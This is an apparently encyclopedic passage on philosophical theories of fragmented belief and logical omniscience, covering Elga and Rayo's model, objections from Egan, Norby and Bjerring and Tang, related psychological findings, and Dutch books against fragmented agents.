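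Watson can be uncertain about a sentence that expresses a logical truth, even though every $P_c$ obeys the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker in treating this uncertainty as partly about language. In some possible worlds people use the word "and" differently, so a sentence that expresses a logical truth in our world expresses something false there. A probability function can give such worlds some weight without breaking those laws.

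A person who understands "and", "or" and "not" can't be unsure about them everywhere, though. Elga and Rayo require that in each condition the person is certain that these words work normally for the salient sentences, meaning those the person is attending to. They prove that this is equivalent to local coherence. For any salient sentences $A$ and $B$, the probabilities must satisfy

$$P_c[\text{not } A] = 1 - P_c[A],$$
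$$P_c[A \text{ or } B] = P_c[A] + P_c[B] - P_c[A \text{ and } B],$$

and "$A$ and $B$" must never be more probable than $A$ or $B$ alone. Different steps of a proof can be obvious in different conditions. Watson can therefore respect each step when he attends to it without being in any condition where he sees where the whole proof leads.

Local coherence is still demanding. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci illustrated this with a card player who is thinking only about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player may correctly assign these probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and the ace of hearts 1/52. Local coherence then requires the player to assign "an ace or a heart" exactly 16/52 immediately, although a sensible person might need a moment to work it out. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model.

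### Choosing what to think about next

Moriarty also tries to win money from Watson. He offers a £5 ticket that pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With $S$ for "it is sunny" and $W$ for "it is windy", the sentence is

$$((S \,\&\, \neg W) \lor S) \;\&\; \big(\neg(W \,\&\, S) \;\&\; ((S \,\&\, W) \lor W)\big).$$

The sentence can't be true, because its first part requires sun, its last part requires wind, and its middle part rules out having both. But at first Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole, so he may think it has some chance of being true.

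Suppose he thinks the sentence has a 25% chance of being true. Buying the ticket straight away then seems worth £20 on average. If he first worked out whether the sentence was true, he would buy the ticket only if it was, and his average profit would be 25% of £95, or £23.75. By his own estimate, working this out is worth up to £3.75, so he should do it if the effort costs him less than that.

In Elga and Rayo's model, thinking is a series of choices about what to attend to. Watson first attends to "$S$" and "$\neg W$", and becomes certain that "$S \,\&\, \neg W$" is true exactly when both are. He then attends to that result together with "$S$", and sees that the first part of Moriarty's sentence is true exactly when it is sunny. After each step he updates every function in his table by Bayes' law. Eventually all the functions assign Moriarty's sentence a probability of zero, and he refuses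 the bet.

The same rule governs what Watson attends to at each step. He could consider a new part of the sentence, go back to an old one, or think about a pleasant childhood memory, and he should choose whichever has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities in his current condition. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the threat of the metareasoning regress, and they avoid part of the difficulty by using the rule to judge Watson's choices from outside, so he doesn't have to calculate expected utilities himself.

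Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, objects that updating every function is too much to ask, since Watson needs to update only the one he is using. Updating all of them would also tend to remove the fragmentation that the theory describes. Lucille learned Gretl's name from the film, and if she had updated every fragment, she could produce the name whenever she wanted. Elga and Rayo call their rule a toy model and say that a more general one would probably leave some functions unchanged.

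Egan also points out that someone can follow the choice rule and still make a serious mistake. A parent who has forgotten a promise to collect the children from school may maximise expected utility by staying at work, given the information they are using. But they should have been using the information about the promise. The rule applies only to how people use the information they bring to mind, so it doesn't rule out mistakes about which information to use.

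### Protection from unreliable sources

Cherniak's case for compartments depends on limited time and a small working memory. Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful even to someone with unlimited memory, because people can't always help believing what an unreliable source leads them to believe. In a unified mind, a false belief of this kind can spread through inference and affect every decision, but fragmentation may limit its effects to a few.

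Suppose a sailor automatically believes what he sees, and a trick of the light makes him see an island where his accurate chart shows open water. If all his beliefs had to agree and he kept believing in the island, he would conclude that the chart was wrong or that he was lost, and change course. If his beliefs are fragmented, he may tell the crew that there is an island ahead while still steering by the chart.

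The sailor would do better still by not believing in the island. Egan assumes that the sailor can't avoid this belief, so he compares the fragmented mind only with the unified mind the sailor would otherwise have. The benefit of fragmentation also depends on which fragment guides the sailor's steering. If the sailor told the crew about the chart but steered by the illusion, fragmentation would make what he said more accurate without improving his steering.

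In Egan's second kind of case, a philosophical argument convinces a student that nothing causes anything. Nobody can play billiards on that assumption, so the student might do best to keep the conclusion for seminars and use ordinary beliefs about causes everywhere else. This case is less persuasive, because a student who relies on causes all day may not really believe the conclusion.

### Norby's case against fragments

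Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments don't correspond to anything psychologists have found. Whether people retrieve a memory depends on cues, such as a picture or the first letters of a name, and two memories in the same system can need different cues. For example, people seem to store facts about animals in one system, but a picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses and not facts about spiders. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. They could miss the contradiction even though all three beliefs are in the same system.

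Norby also argues that the theory is empty. It predicts that people will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" means that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding behaviour, the prediction is only that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists could make the prediction informative by discovering which cues lead people to use which beliefs. Norby thinks those discoveries would then explain the behaviour without any mention of fragments.

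A weaker version of the theory would claim only that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances. But people also sometimes act on things they don't believe. Suppose someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. The weaker version provides no way to distinguish going along with a description from believing it.

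Elga and Rayo can answer the point about psychology because they don't claim that the rows of an access table match parts of the brain. Ordinary decision theory also attributes probabilities to people without describing how their brains store them.

They answer the charge of emptiness by saying that a table should have few enough rows to describe behaviour systematically, but enough to account for most of it. Two rows are enough to predict where Lewis will point when asked for north, which way he will set off for a town to the north, and how he will draw a map of Princeton. If every new observation required another row, the table would only be a list of things he had done. Egan agrees that the number of rows needs a limit, but thinks where to set it is an open and urgent question.

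Elga and Rayo ascribe a belief to someone only if that person's access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief. In the gold tooth case, going along with a phrase in one conversation isn't enough. But the rule gives no clear answer about Lewis, who in some situations acted as if the tracks ran north–south and in others didn't. Elga and Rayo accept that the relationship between beliefs and access tables is messy.

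### Psychological evidence for separate stores

Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum avoid the charge of emptiness by tying fragments to how a mind stores information. Egan cites their work in discussing two patterns. First, new evidence often changes some of a person's stored beliefs but not others, which would make sense if the mind stored the same information more than once. Second, people who learn that a piece of evidence was false may give up the belief it supported but keep other conclusions they drew from that belief.

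These patterns fit fragmentation but don't prove it, because someone with a single store of beliefs could also forget to remove a conclusion after rejecting the evidence for it.

Elga and Rayo cite psychology experiments on knowledge partitioning that are closer to Lewis's example. In 2000, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how fires would spread. The commanders could give conflicting predictions about the same fire, with the same physics, depending on whether the researchers described it as a fire to bring under control or as one that firefighters had lit to burn off fuel.

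If separate storage causes such contradictions, bringing the beliefs together should reduce them. Cherniak discusses experiments published in 1960 by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that people's beliefs on related subjects became more consistent after he simply asked them to state those beliefs. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. It suggests that people try to resolve contradictions, but only among beliefs they have in mind at the same time.

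### Beliefs as answers to questions

Yalcin and Daniel Hoek divide a person's beliefs by question instead of by situation. They treat a question as a way of sorting possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" sorts worlds by which apartment she lives in, and "Who lives in 23-H?" sorts them by who lives in that apartment. If Ogden lives alone in 23-H, that fact answers both questions, but Jack believes it only as an answer to the first.

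Hoek also has an account of the minimum logic people need. On this account, people who believe an answer to a large question also believe what it implies about any smaller question the large one contains. For instance, if Jack could say who lives in each apartment on his floor, he could also say who lives in 23-H. But he needn't combine answers to separate questions, so he can still miss conclusions that depend on several of them.

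This divides beliefs less arbitrarily than choosing whichever set of situations best summarises someone's behaviour. But some people can use an answer for one action and not for another, even when the question stays the same. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a visual disorder who couldn't say at what angle a slot was tilted or turn a card to match it. Yet when asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. Similarly, cyclists usually start a right turn by steering slightly to the left, but most would tell a learner the opposite. A theory that divides beliefs by question would therefore also have to specify how the person gives the answer.

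### Omniscience within a single fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that dividing a mind into fragments leaves each fragment logically omniscient. In Stalnaker's theory, each fragment is a set of possible worlds, and logic holds in all of them. A fragment that contains a proof's premises and rules of inference must therefore also contain the conclusion, however long the proof is.

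They show that even a small fragment can have this problem. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" can lead to theorems so complicated that nobody could see at once that they follow, yet the person would know all of them without any effort.

A defender could deny that any fragment contains both the premises and the rules. Bjerring and Tang reply that this would break the mind into implausibly small pieces, and they know of no findings in cognitive science that suggest so much division. If the mind were this divided, someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without being able to conclude that it has many fountains. A theory that allowed this couldn't explain why ordinary people are reasonably good at simple logic.

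Another defence is that a person can know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. Students often struggle to see that a long formula has the form "if A, then B". But Bjerring and Tang point out that the person in their argument understands both premises, so it is hard to explain why they wouldn't see that the rule applies.

Bjerring and Tang raise the same objection to Elga and Rayo's model, which partly avoids it. In each condition, Watson has to be certain about "and", "or" and "not" only as they apply to the sentences he is attending to, so he can be ignorant of a distant conclusion as long as he hasn't attended to the steps that lead to it. But Elga and Rayo also prove that if someone is certain in some condition that these words work normally in every sentence, their probabilities in that condition are perfectly coherent, which amounts to logical omniscience.

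A first-year logic student who has just learned the general rules seems to be in that position. Elga and Rayo could reply that believing a general rule consists in how someone behaves across the whole table. The student might state the rule correctly and apply it to each example without being certain, in any one condition, of everything it covers. That reply would protect the theory, but the theory then couldn't represent what the student has learned as a single piece of information.

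### Bets that exploit two fragments

A fragmented person can fall for a Dutch book. Suppose Lewis is 90% sure on the train that the tracks run north–south, and 90% sure on Nassau Street that they run east–west. On the train, a bookmaker sells him an 85-cent ticket that pays \$1 if the tracks run north–south. On the street, the bookmaker sells him another 85-cent ticket that pays \$1 if they run east–west. Each ticket seems worth 90 cents when Lewis buys it. But he has paid \$1.70 for two tickets that can't both win, so he loses at least 70 cents.

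The bookmaker can profit in this way from any two fragments that give the same claim different probabilities. The largest guaranteed win for each \$1 at stake is the difference between those probabilities, which is 80 cents in this example.

Both purchases are rational under Elga and Rayo's choice rule, since each has the highest expected utility in the condition where Lewis makes it. Their theory can therefore count every one of a person's choices as rational even if together they guarantee a loss. A defender could accept this and say that the rule is for judging single choices, and that a separate test could judge how well the fragments fit together.

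The bookmaker needs to know both of Lewis's maps, when he uses each one, and how to reach him in both places. The trick is also harder if Lewis finds the north–south ticket in his pocket while buying the east–west one, because he may then think about both beliefs at once and notice the contradiction. People can lose money in the same way without a bookmaker. An investor who is optimistic when deciding what to buy and pessimistic when deciding what to sell will keep buying at high prices and selling at low ones.

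Even a person with a single belief state can't avoid every Dutch book, but logical inductors limit how much fast traders can win from them. Elga and Rayo's theory has no comparable guarantee, so the bookmaker could sell Lewis the same two tickets every day.

Lewis could limit his losses by keeping a record of his bets and comparing his maps whenever his losses passed a certain amount. If finding out which way the tracks run would take \$5 worth of effort, and he loses 70 cents each time, the effort pays for itself once it prevents eight losses. For this to work, he would need to be able to see the record both on the train and on the street.
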